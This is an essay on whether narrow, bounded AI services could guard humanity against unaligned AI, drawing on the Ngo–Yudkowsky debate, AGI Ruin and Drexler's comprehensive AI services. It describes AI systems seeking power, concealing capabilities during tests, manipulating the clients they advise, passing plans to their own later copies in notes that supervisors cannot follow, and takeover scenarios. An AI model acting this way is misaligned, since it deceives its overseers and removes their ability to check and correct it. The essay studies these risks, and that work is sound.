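# Can humanity be protected from unaligned AI by AI systems that do only narrow, decomposable tasks?

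## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of its work concerns *unaligned AI*, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend and would reject. One idea for protecting against such systems is to use other AI systems, each given only a small, bounded part of the work so that none of them is dangerous. Some researchers hold that protection requires one large intervention, called a pivotal act, and that only an AI with dangerous strategic abilities could carry it out. Others hold that many bounded AI services, each too limited or too short-sighted to pose a threat, could together provide the protection.

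Both sides start from the worry that AI could take control from people. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) describes autonomous agents, much more intelligent than people and with large-scale goals that conflict with human ones, gaining control of humanity's future. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) explains why such agents might seek control. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans well has a reason to gain and keep it. Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, called the figure highly unstable, and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

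### The five-year task

Protecting humanity could mean, for example, spending five years keeping any unaligned AI from gaining a lasting hold on the world. That requires detecting such systems, judging how dangerous each one is, choosing a response, carrying it out, and adapting all of this as AI improves. The question is how much of this work consists of *narrow tasks*, which have a limited scope, a limited duration and a result that people can judge on its own.

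Much of the detection work fits the definition. An AI system could read one night's network logs from one data centre and flag every transfer large enough to be a copy of an AI model. The job ends by morning, and an engineer can check each flagged transfer. Carrying out a response often fits too. The Cold Takes blog post *High-level hopes for AI alignment* suggests that limited AI could patch security holes that dangerous AI systems would otherwise exploit.

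Judging whether an AI model is dangerous is only partly a narrow task. A fixed test can show that a model can break into a server, but a low score may mean either that the model can't do it or that it is hiding the ability. Cold Takes compares this problem to detecting drug use in professional cycling, where Lance Armstrong looked unusually clean for years because he concealed his drug use so well.

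Choosing a response is harder to confine to a narrow task. Whether to disconnect a suspect system, warn its owner or keep watching depends on what the owner, rival companies and governments will do next, and a bad choice may become apparent only a year later. Adaptation has no natural end, because methods that catch this year's systems may miss next year's, and nobody can judge a change of plan until those later systems exist. Work like this is a *long-horizon task*, one whose success depends on many connected decisions and becomes clear only after a long time.

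*Decomposition* means splitting a task into subtasks and combining their results into a result for the whole. The *integration work* left after the split consists of choosing the subtasks, combining the results, and changing the plan when the world changes. In the five-year task, reading logs and patching software are easy to split into subtasks, but most of the choosing and adapting is integration work. If a single AI system does all the integration work, the split adds little safety, because that system needs much the same strategic abilities as one that does the whole job.

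*Oversight* means judging what an AI does and correcting it, and either people or other AI systems can do it. It relies on the fact that a good answer is often easier to recognise than to produce. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying the primes in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. This *gap between checking and producing* might let people, or a weak AI, supervise a stronger one. Cold Takes borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child cannot judge a business plan, but if the candidates criticise one another, the child may only have to check some basic facts. The size of the gap varies widely between tasks. A patch for a known security hole can be checked quickly by trying the attack again,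 whereas the only full test of a five-year plan takes five years.

### Three senses of "narrow"

People call an AI narrow for three different reasons, and the debate often mixes them.

An AI may have limited *knowledge or skill*. Cold Takes gives the example of a system that can help with alignment research (making AI pursue the goals people intend) but does not understand human psychology, and so cannot deceive or manipulate anyone. Developers might try to build such a system by leaving certain kinds of information out of its training.

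Limited *scope* is a property of the assignment. Translating one page of a contract is a narrow task, even for a translator who speaks nine languages. Scope also covers how much freedom the assignment leaves. Cold Takes contrasts an AI that must write the code a particular person would write with an AI that must write whatever code achieves a given goal. The second assignment is open-ended and rewards any method that works.

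A system's *reach of goals* is how far ahead and how widely its aims extend. Cold Takes observes that an AI with very short-run aims might still want power, but only for the next few hours, so it would have no reason to behave well today in order to take over next month. Aims can also be limited in size. A system with odd but easily satisfied aims would behave strangely but wouldn't need to defeat anybody. A *short-horizon system* is one whose developers try to limit its reach through training. They reward only the immediate result of each step and intend the system to have no goals beyond that step.

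A highly capable AI can have narrow goals without being narrow in any other way. For example, a system might know as much as the best biologists, lawyers and programmers, accept any assignment a company gives it, and have no goals about anything that happens after tonight. Its safety would depend entirely on that lack of longer-range goals. Its good behaviour would be weak evidence that it lacked them, because a system that had them would have reason to behave just as well during testing.

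Carlsmith worries about AI systems with advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best people at some work that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is reasonably accurate about what gaining power over people would lead to. Limits on knowledge or skill can remove the capability or the accurate model. Limits on the reach of a system's goals leave both in place but remove the motive for a takeover. A small assignment restricts what the system can see and touch on that occasion but changes neither its skills nor its goals, so an AI assigned only to read last night's logs may still be able to plan a takeover.

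### Whether safety composes

The answer depends on whether people can decompose the protective work into narrow tasks, or whether too much of it would remain as integration work. If they can decompose it, the answer also depends on whether the combined system is safe when each piece is.

*Safety composes* when a safety property that holds for every part of a system must also hold for the whole. Some properties behave this way. If no program on a computer can send data over the network, the computer cannot send any either. But two medicines, each harmless at its dose, can injure a patient who takes both. Cold Takes describes a similar possibility for teams of limited AIs. One AI might work slowly and weigh hundreds of options for every line of code, another might learn to imitate its choices quickly, and others might summarise results and hand out parts of the task. The team would be much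 more powerful than any member and, depending on the details, more dangerous.

When safety fails to compose, engineers call the resulting accidents system accidents. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology explains in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* that these accidents arise from interactions among components, whereas older accident models look for a component that failed. She applied the idea to five spacecraft accidents of the 1990s. According to *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, in most cases the hardware and software worked to specification, but their combined behaviour led to disaster.

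One of the five was Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never sent a signal from the surface. The primary account is *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA. The lander had to descend on its engines and cut them within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or it might overturn. A magnetic sensor in each of the three legs detected contact. The flight software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row from any one leg as a landing. But the legs unfolded earlier, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the jolt briefly set off the sensors. In ground tests, the false signal lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds on average. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and a signal of 10 to 20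 milliseconds sometimes does.

The software stored the false landing and did not erase it. About a minute later, at a height of 40 metres, the radar triggered a check for faulty sensors and released the command that could stop the engines. The check looked for any sensor that was signalling contact at that instant, but the jolt had died away by then, so every sensor passed as healthy. With a landing on record, a healthy sensor and the command released, the software cut the engines. JPL's board calculated that the lander was then falling at about 13 metres per second and hit the ground at 20 to 22, against a planned 2.4. One extra line of code prevents the fault by clearing the stored landing in every cycle, after the software reads the sensor and before it checks whether the last two readings were both positive. Engineers added this line to the software of the 2001 lander.

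The engineers had good reasons for each piece. Sampling began before the lander entered the atmosphere to avoid sudden changes in processor load, which had caused trouble on other missions. The sensor check worked when they tested it with a sensor stuck in the "on" position, and this made them more confident in the software.

The lander's software met its own specification but violated the requirements for the whole system. Those requirements included a rule that the software must not use the touchdown data until the lander was 12 metres (later 40) above the surface. Engineers omitted that rule when they carried the requirements over into the software specification, and JPL's board describes the software as improperly implemented. Leveson's statement that the parts worked to specification covers most of her cases, but she does not apply it to this lander by name. The case still bears on composition,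 because deriving each part's specification from the needs of the whole is integration work, and the omission happened during that work.

The cause is also only probable. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not exclude other failures, though it had little doubt about this one. Part of the board's evidence came from tests on the 2001 lander. Engineers unfolded its legs twice in a chamber at Martian temperatures, and both times at least one leg produced a signal long enough to stop the engines.

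Several separate checks also failed to catch the fault. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal, but engineers didn't consider it when they reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent from that review. Tests of the software covered its written requirements, which lacked the crucial sentence. A test of the legs and software together in June 1998 might have exposed the fault, but a wiring error kept the sensors from signaling, and the technicians fixed the wiring without repeating the test. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts listed a premature touchdown signal among the possible failures, but the contractor's description of the design and testing satisfied them. The fault was discovered only after the loss, when a test engineer working on the 2001 lander pressed the touchdown button too early and let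 go, and the engine shutdown still followed.

A backup is little help against this type of fault. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, the main guidance computer and its backup received the same unexpected input and, according to Leveson, both shut down as their designers intended. Similarly, if one copy of an AI model does the work and another checks it, the second may miss the first's errors because it has the same weakness.

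A protective effort that lasts years can also decay over that time. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed at least 2,000 people. The worker who washed the plant's pipes knew that the valves leaked, but he thought checking the seal was someone else's job. The maintenance department was responsible for inserting the safety disc, but its instruction sheet did not mention the task. Over the preceding years, the managers had also reduced the plant's safety margin through several separate decisions. They halved the maintenance and operating staff, switched off the refrigeration and raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match.

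The comparison with AI overstates the danger in one way and understates it in another. The lander had one attempt, and nobody could watch it, whereas people who run thousands of small AI services can observe the whole system every day and repair it where the pieces don't fit together. But nothing aboard the lander was trying to make it crash. A chance jolt exposed the gap between two sound parts, while an unaligned AI could search for such gaps. Carlsmith makes the same point with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, while a power-seeking AI would try to defeat the people containing it.

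## The argument that protection takes one large, long-horizon act

The best-known case against protection by limited AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Ngo and Yudkowsky debated it in September 2021, in a written conversation that MIRI arranged and later published. Richard Ngo, who wrote *AGI safety from first principles*, was more hopeful about limited systems. Yudkowsky put the case again in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. It rests on five premises:

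1. Soon after the first developers can build an AI that could destroy the world, others will be able to build one too.
2. Stopping all of them takes a very large act.
3. People cannot perform that act alone or with the help of weak AI.
4. An AI that can perform it must plan over long horizons in the open world.
5. The ability to plan in this way is dangerous in itself, whatever the assignment.

If all five premises hold, any AI strong enough to protect humanity is also strong enough to destroy it. Yudkowsky did not number the premises himself, and he asked readers not to call any one point his main argument, since he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. He does think a safe version is possible. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) in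 six months. His claim is about what developers will build first, with present methods and little time.

### A short window and a very large act

In the best case Yudkowsky describes to Ngo, only a few groups have AGI for somewhere between three months and two years. During that window, they can agree not to make their systems more powerful. After it, too many groups have the code, and one of them will increase its system's power until it destroys the world. *AGI Ruin* predicts that five more actors will have the capability to destroy the world within two years of the leader, because GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run, are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. If the leading developers all held back, they would only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

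Yudkowsky does not derive these numbers, but the first premise depends only on their general direction, and Ngo did not dispute that others would catch up. He was unsure how governments would behave in the meantime, and he expected people to take AGI much more seriously once early systems had produced wealth and scientific advances. A window of three months would leave time for little besides one prepared act, while a longer one would allow protective work that improves by trial and error.

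In Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act, an AI designs self-replicating machines of molecular size, releases them into the open air and uses them to melt every GPU on Earth. He does not propose doing this. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power required, and he thinks it would be needlessly hard to do safely because the machines would have to find chips in a very complicated environment. He uses the example to discuss the scale of the act without naming the one he has in mind, which he says is easier to align but just as politically unacceptable. Because he doesn't name that act, nobody else can check how capable an AI it would need.

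The second premise assumes that one unaligned AI, built anywhere, is enough to end the world. *AGI Ruin* supports this with a scenario in which a very capable AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and bribes or persuades someone to mix the products. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. The people in this scenario have no comparable AI. If defenders used strong systems to screen DNA orders, watch data centres and repair insecure software, a new unaligned AI might exist for a while without establishing itself permanently. Protection would then be more like the five-year task than a single act.

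Two researchers objected to the premise along these lines in 2022. Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He argued that aligned AI can reduce the danger through several contributions, none of which has to be decisive. It can advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and take up the resources and openings that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. Andrew Critch objected both to the premise and to the intention to carry out such an act. He argued that a company that plans to force a halt on everyone else gives its rivals a reason to distrust it and to race, and that governments and other institutions outside the company could share the work of ending the danger.

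These objections weaken the claim that protection takes a single act more than the claim that it takes a large one. The separate contributions must still add up to enough protection, and the total may be as demanding as Yudkowsky thinks. But no one AI has to supply all of it, and people can notice and repair a partial failure if they have time. How much time they have depends on how fast an unaligned AI could grow once it escaped, and Yudkowsky and Christiano expect very different speeds.

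### Whether weak AI could be enough

Nobody has named a pivotal act that a harmlessly weak AI could perform, and *AGI Ruin* argues that none exists. Other developers do not want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people who would try to stop them. People can't do the job with their present abilities, so they need an AI that can do things they could not work out for themselves, and such an AI is too capable to be harmless through weakness alone. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky likewise says that he could build something very safe if it didn't need any abilities to save the world.

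Ngo suggested two acts that might need less power. One was to monitor every potential AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either fearing that the other was racing in secret. Yudkowsky replied that countries don't behave that way, and that any monitoring they would accept would fail once the know-how had spread. He added that the AI contributed little to this plan, so people could ask why they hadn't already done it. Ngo's other suggestion was to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs strong enough to frighten the key decision-makers into slowing AI down. Yudkowsky took this to mean superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst domain for trying to align an AI. His reply doesn't distinguish between manipulating officials and showing them something they can verify. A demonstration that other experts can repeat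 does not depend on the persuasive skill of the system that found it.

Asking why people don't do it already is a good test of a plan that lacks an idea or political consent, but a weaker one of a plan that lacks labour. Engineers know how to read a network log, but there are far too few of them to read every log in every data centre every night. An AI no cleverer than those engineers could do it, because it would be cheap and could run in thousands of copies. It could not supply the consent of the governments and companies that own the data centres, so Yudkowsky's reply still holds on that point.

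He applied the same test two months later in a conversation with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Shah mentioned that narrow AI could help alignment researchers review the literature. Yudkowsky answered that if such help could save the world, people should be spending at least 50 million dollars on it that day, and that if they could not spend the money usefully, they could not build the dataset to train a narrow AI to do it either. Shah thought the spending did not sound crazy, but he agreed that literature reviews were not the main thing.

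*AGI Ruin* gives a further reason to doubt weak systems, which is that an AI could not practise the act it has to perform. Developers can train an AI on millions of attempts only when failure has minor consequences. They cannot run a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, and they would not get a thousand tries at burning the world's GPUs, because people would notice. To succeed at such an act, an AI must therefore generalise its skills far beyond the cases it trained on, and its good behaviour must generalise just as far. This is a strong objection to relying on a single act but a weaker one to daily protective work, where each night's logs supply new examples and developers can correct the previous day's mistakes, although an intelligent opponent would keep changing what the examples look like.

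### Why the plan itself may be dangerous

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated the dialogue and wrote notes on the fourth premise. If a short series of simple actions could save the world, he reasoned, people could just get started. So a plan that works is probably long, and it must include ways to correct its course when something unexpected happens. He and Yudkowsky call this *consequentialist* planning, which means choosing actions for their predicted results. (The ethical theory of the same name is a different matter.)

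Plans fail when their parts work against each other. In Soares's example, a plan trades five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges, for a net loss of one orange. A good plan has few such conflicts, and its steps reinforce one another like the light waves in a laser. To hit a small, distant target, the laser has to refocus in fog and get around mirrors. People who try to switch an AI off or change its goal obstruct its plan as fog and mirrors obstruct the laser. The skills that keep the plan on target will therefore tend to work against those people too, unless someone has found a way to make an exception for them. Yudkowsky approved of the laser analogy.

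Ngo asked whether an AI could plan without acting, either by writing its plans down for people to read or by planning only for imaginary situations. Yudkowsky granted that a planner for imaginary situations could be somewhat safer, but thought people would overrate the difference. He argued that giving it a description of the real world would make it the dangerous kind of planner without changing anything inside it. Ngo then asked whether training could make an AI spend 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs molecular machines and spends 1 per cent of its time on how to kill its operators is already lethal.

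Shah's answer, which is more useful for the question of narrow tasks, is that a written plan can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that the people carrying it out do not realise where it leads. How much protection this gives depends on whether people can understand the plan. Security engineers can read a proposal to patch a list of servers. But Yudkowsky pointed out that a plan for molecular machines might consist of megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and no person could check what they were all for.

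Protection split into narrow tasks still requires planning. Soares noted that people and an AI who keep revising a plan together are still carrying out a plan in his sense, to the extent that it works. If a thousand narrow systems protect the world for five years, the steering happens in combining their work, and Soares's argument does not specify who does this. If people choose the target and understand each change of course, the ability to correct course belongs largely to an organisation whose members can object, but if they approve changes they don't understand, it belongs to the AI.

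*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (Gillen and Barnett, 2024) takes this reasoning from pivotal acts to large-scale science, such as curing cancer or repeating the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its authors call a task *hard* when only a tiny share of the possible sequences of actions succeeds, when people can describe the result they want but not the steps to it, and when the obstacles are varied and new. They define a *consequentialist goal* as one whose success depends only on the state of the world that results. If A stands for the early actions, S for the later state and G for success, the condition is

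P(G | S, A) = P(G | S).

Under this definition, once someone knows how things turned out, learning what the AI did reveals nothing more about whether it reached its goal. "Cure this patient" nearly fits, but "always follow this procedure" does not, because success depends on the early actions themselves.

Gillen and Barnett argue that developers who select for success at hard tasks will tend to get systems that pursue outcomes. The number of possible obstacles is enormous, so storing the desired outcome and working out a response when an obstacle appears takes much less computation than preparing every response in advance. Such a system will also have to decide for itself what to learn next. They give the example of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who explained how nerve cells carry signals. The discovery began with the fact that some squid have nerve fibres large enough to put electrodes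 inside. A supervisor who did not know the subject could hardly have told them to learn about squid.

This explains well why research is hard to reduce to a fixed list of subtasks, but it is less convincing as evidence that one mind must hold the whole plan. The Manhattan Project employed well over a hundred thousand people, and most of them knew little beyond their own jobs. A small group of leaders integrated the work, and they did need to pursue an outcome over several years. The example suggests that a large project can consist mostly of narrow work and still need long-horizon planning. Gillen and Barnett are fairly confident of most of their individual claims but think it plausible that mistakes in some sections would dramatically change their conclusions.

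### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky supports the fifth premise by comparing problem-solving to driving. An AI trained to drive red cars very well will also be able to drive blue cars, even if it has never seen one, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. Developers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't make it excellent at driving red cars and unable to drive blue ones. *AGI Ruin* argues that, in the same way, the methods training finds most easily for the problems people want solved will also work on problems they would rather leave alone.

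As evidence, Yudkowsky told Ngo that people design cars even though evolution never gave them a part of the brain for it. He also cited GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which covered a wider range of subjects with a simpler design than he had expected. Ngo saw a possible bias in the other direction, since people tend to lump human abilities together as long as nobody knows how they work. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens. For example, someone who didn't know about eyes, ears, or the separate brain regions that serve them would be too quick to assume that any mind that sees must also hear.

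The comparison with cars is about ability, so it allows for an AI that can drive blue cars but refuses. To show danger, the argument also needs a reason to expect bad aims. Soares offers a partial one in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), a post whose status he gave as "Vague, sorry". He uses "wanting" to describe an AI's behaviour, whatever goes on inside it. An AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Long-horizon tasks, such as large new engineering projects, involve steering a complicated world into an unusual state despite repeated surprises. An AI that succeeds at them will probably be good at returning to its target after each surprise, which is close to wanting in this sense.

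The definition makes the link strong but leaves open whose target it is. A person could describe the latest obstacle to a language model each morning, ask for a way around it, and act on the answer. The person and the model together would want the outcome in Soares's sense, while the model might want only to answer each question well. Carlsmith makes a related argument about AI that developers reward one step at a time. Some long tasks are also easy to split up. Soares's other example of a long-horizon task is writing a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing, but an author can decide on the ending first, write it down, and then plant hints in each chapter. His link looks strongest for tasks where new obstacles keep arising, which include most protective work.

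### Ngo's candidates for a safer system

Ngo began with the example of one AI that sets mathematics problems and another that solves them. The solver might become far better than any person at proving theorems without acquiring goals about the outside world. He thought human ambition was a poor guide to such a system for two reasons. Humans evolved while struggling to survive and compete with one another, and the genome can pass on so little knowledge that each person has to relearn what their parents knew, which favoured very general learners. A neural network trained on mathematics faces neither pressure.

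Yudkowsky conceded that a system with a huge store of memorised proof patterns and a powerful search might prove theorems beyond human reach without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He said that if printing one machine-checkable proof could save the world, he would switch to that plan immediately, but he knew of no pivotal act that consists of proving theorems.

Ngo proposed science as the next step up from mathematics. Yudkowsky replied that science differs in that people have to understand and judge the results, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. The AI also has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it usually has to design experiments, which means planning actions to gain information. He accepted that an AI which only studied data from a particle collider that it neither built nor ran would be less dangerous than an active scientist, but again said he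 saw no way to get a pivotal act from it.

Ngo's second candidate, the one most relevant to decomposition, is a hypothetical agent that developers train on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It reasons well within that time, but after a week or a month it forgets what it was doing, because nothing in its training rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky thought it sensible to limit how much an AI can keep in view, but he did not think that all such precautions together would make a pivotal act safe. Information about earlier events can leak past the limit through the data or the system's internal state. An AI may also handle more than it was trained on. Yudkowsky recalled a language model called Transformer-XL that trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then handled about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase, though a hundredfold one would have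 surprised him a little. AI models can now complete much longer tasks than they could then.

Yudkowsky then asked what anyone would do with an intelligence weakened in this way. An obvious answer is to give it a long task in short pieces. Gillen and Barnett examine a plan of this kind, in which a hypothetical research assistant does the equivalent of four hours of human work very quickly and then reports back. They want it to speed up alignment research by a factor of 30, so that a year's progress takes less than two weeks. To keep that pace, the human researcher has to read the last result, understand it and set a new task every eight minutes (four hours divided by 30).

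They argue that such an assistant is either useless or unsafe. If developers wipe its memory after each piece, it will spend all of the next four hours catching up, as a newcomer to the Manhattan Project would have. If it keeps its skills and knowledge, it is no longer the isolated four-hour worker that seemed safe. The pieces are also hard to judge. A proof that takes a person 12 hours would span three pieces, and after the first one the researcher could not tell whether the assistant was making progress or only appeared to be.

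The argument is strong against a plan in which one overworked supervisor oversees a 30-fold speed-up. A smaller speed-up, or more supervisors, would ease the time pressure, and written notes could pass on much of what is lost when an AI's memory is wiped. Hospitals keep treating patients through many changes of shift because each nurse can read the chart. But the notes help with safety only while people can follow them. If the AI writes notes that only its next copy understands, those notes contain the long-range plan and nobody is supervising it.

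Alignment research was also the pivotal act that Ngo defended at greatest length. He expected AI systems to become much better than people at understanding the world, and so at research, before they became much better at seeking power. Yudkowsky thought alignment research was one of the most dangerous uses of such systems, because an AI that solved alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, while designing molecular machines requires neither. He argued that anyone able to make the research system safe could have performed some other pivotal act sooner and more easily.

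Shah made the proposal concrete by suggesting that an AI could attach short descriptions to the parts of a neural network so that people could follow how it works, rewrite the network as a readable computer program, or search for inputs that make another AI misbehave. Yudkowsky replied that "AI helping with alignment" could mean anything from help with literature reviews, which would be safe but change little, to handing over the textbook from the future, which would take a system powerful enough to matter and also to kill everyone. Shah's tools fell in between, and Yudkowsky had similar ideas on his own list of things to try. He expected them to fall short because better tools for looking inside an AI might only show more clearly that it was planning to kill people, without giving anyone a way to change that. Shah pointed out that developers can change the system by training it on the inputs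 that made it misbehave. Yudkowsky doubted that good behaviour learned on safe examples would survive the move to far more powerful systems.

This exchange reflects a disagreement about how AI improves. Shah expected systems to start as collections of shallow rules of thumb that gradually deepen until they amount to the kind of planning Yudkowsky fears. He took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. If progress is gradual, there may be a long period when AI systems can do a large share of the protective work but are still too shallow to plan a takeover. Yudkowsky treated a version of this as possible. When asked how designing molecular machines differs from predicting how proteins fold, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 already did, he told Ngo that the question might be a real crux. If both tasks needed the same kind of thinking, people could perhaps design the machines with a successor to AlphaFold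 that was just as safe. He didn't believe they did, but he ranked such a narrow engineering system among the more plausible miracles one could name in advance.

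## Drexler's proposal to use many bounded AI services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, treats safe narrow systems for advanced engineering as the normal result of AI development, whereas Yudkowsky thought such a system would be close to a miracle. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on molecular machines, wrote the report at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argues that AI can come to outperform people at every kind of work without anyone building a single agent with all of these abilities. He calls the alternative, a collection of many bounded services, *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS). If he is right, the people responsible for the five-year task could have very strong AI before they face a very strong opponent, and none of that AI would need long-range aims.

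### What a service is

A service is a task that a system performs for a client. The client may be a person or another program, so services can use narrower services. For example, a self-driving car's planning software uses its vision software. According to Drexler, services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

Drexler's main example is translation. The system takes text in one language, returns it in another, and then the task ends. Translating well requires broad knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, so developers have good reason to supply it. But the system needs no goal beyond translating the text it is given. CAIS therefore limits the scope of a system's tasks and the reach of its goals, while allowing its knowledge to be as broad as the task requires.

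A bounded task needs limits on time and resources as well as a small goal. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, from about 1990, that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. The machine in this example has only one game to play but no limit on the resources it can use. If it had two minutes and one computer, trying to take over a second computer would mostly waste time. Drexler argues that acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown are useful mainly for goals that extend into the indefinite future. In a bounded task, these behaviours use up time and computing power, so developers who optimise a system for speed and economy will tend to remove them.

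This explains why a bounded task doesn't reward power-seeking, but a system that does its short tasks well may still have a long-term goal. Pressure for efficiency would remove that goal only if the goal slowed the work by an amount developers could measure.

### General ability without a general agent

A collection of AI services can have general intelligence, usually thought of as one mind's ability to learn almost anything, if one of the services develops new ones. When a client wants something no existing system does, one service interprets the request and asks questions. Others propose a design, build it, test it, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Each of these jobs ends, and because the product is a separate piece of software, no system has to rewrite itself.

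Drexler also separates learning from using what has been learned. He points out that a brilliant scientist who could no longer form lasting memories could still solve problems. Similarly, a released version of an AI system can stay fixed while developers collect experience from thousands of copies and use it to train the next version. Self-driving cars already improve this way. This helps with safety because engineers can test the exact version they deploy, whereas an agent that keeps changing itself may no longer behave as it did when tested.

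Planning can also be divided among bounded services. In Drexler's sketch of an engineering service, one component discusses the client's wishes and another turns them into a technical specification. A third repeatedly generates designs, simulates them and scores the results. No component is tasked with bringing about a state of the world, and the client decides what to build. The finished design can still be dangerous. Yudkowsky's point about megabytes of instructions that no person can check applies equally whether ten services or a single agent produced the design.

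An adviser might also manipulate its client. Suppose it recommends action *a*, and *V* is the value of the outcome compared with doing nothing. If developers reward the adviser for actual results, it will try to maximise

P(client does *a*) × E(*V* | *a*),

where the second factor is the expected value if the client follows the advice. The adviser can raise its score by being more persuasive, even if the advice gets no better. Drexler proposes rewarding only the second factor, which does not depend on whether the client agrees. For a five-year plan, though, nobody can observe that value in time to train on it. Developers would have to use someone's estimate, and the adviser might learn to produce plans that merely look good to the estimator.

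### Defence in a prepared world

CAIS doesn't prevent anyone from building a dangerous agent. It makes building one easier, because comprehensive services include the service of building agents, and Drexler thinks somebody will probably do it unless others actively prevent it. He hopes strong services will come first, because an unaligned agent would then appear in a world that already has comparable AI working on defence.

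Drexler develops this point with a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that an AI has a "superpower", in hacking for example, only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An agent that could break into every computer in an unprepared world may have no such superpower in a world where equally capable systems have spent years finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Drexler notes that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security. These proofs are valuable, but they cover only the properties that engineers have specified and don't protect against a bribed administrator.

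Preparation would begin with a simulated contest in which some AI systems design attacks and others design defences. The simulations would favour the attackers' methods, but the defenders would have far more resources. Governments, or whoever runs the defence, would then build the designs that survived, with a generous margin. After that, they would watch for dangerous physical capabilities and block them when necessary.

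Focusing on physical capabilities makes part of the five-year task easier. Inspectors may not be able to determine an AI's aims, but they can estimate how many chips, how much electricity and what laboratory equipment it could control. An upper limit on these would show the most harm it could do, whatever its aims. But stolen software is easy to hide and copy, so this method becomes weaker as dangerous AI needs fewer chips.

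Drexler calls this plan an abstract sketch and leaves open who would run the security services and how rival states would agree to them. He also assumes that defenders can prepare without opposition, which is hard in the short window Yudkowsky expects. The plan is an answer to the claim that only a dominant agent can protect the world, but it needs time and political consent.

### The five-year task as a tree of services

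Drexler's model can be applied to a five-year plan, though he does not work through one himself. The client is a government or a group of governments, and the whole assignment is at the top of the tree. Five branches lead down from the assignment to services that finish within hours or weeks.

| Branch | Examples of bounded services | Integration work that remains | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
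| Detect | Read one night's logs from one data centre; compare one site's power use with its declared work | Connect weak signals from different places; decide where to look next | Analysts, with AI that ranks the signals |
| Judge | Run one test on one model; write the best case that the model is dangerous, or that it is harmless | Decide whether a low score shows inability or concealment | A panel of evaluators from several organisations |
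| Choose | Draft options; predict one company's reaction to one option | Weigh the options against law, alliances and the risk of waiting | Officials with legal authority |
| Carry out | Patch one program; suspend one account; isolate one server | Put the steps in order and stop if the situation changes | An incident commander, using rules approved in advance |
| Adapt | Build a detector to a specification; attack last month's defences | Notice that the specification is out of date; decide which services to add or retire | A standing planning staff |

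Most of the labour is in the second column, and most of the long-horizon work is in the third. How much the tree adds to safety therefore depends on whether people can do the jobs in the last column.

Suppose a service flags a large transfer from a data centre at two in the morning. Within minutes, other services identify the receiving account, compare the file with the AI models stored at the site and look for harmless explanations. An engineer can check each answer. A rule that officials approved months earlier holds the transfer for an hour. Somebody then has to answer two questions that fall outside the task of any single service, which are whether the transfer is connected to a sudden rental of chips abroad and whether suspending the account would alert an AI that already has a copy of itself elsewhere.

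Analysts would have too many possible connections to check. If 200 data centres each produce five flags a night, checking all 1,000 at ten minutes each takes 21 people working eight-hour shifts. But 1,000 flags form 499,500 pairs, and spending even one minute on each pair would take more than 1,000 shifts. An AI will therefore have to choose which pairs analysts see. This task ends every morning and requires no long-term goals, yet it determines much of what the organisation knows. If the AI consistently misses one type of connection, the analysts won't notice. They could test it with planted cases or review a random sample of the pairs it rejected, but a sample of 500 would have only about a one in a thousand chance of including a single hidden connection.

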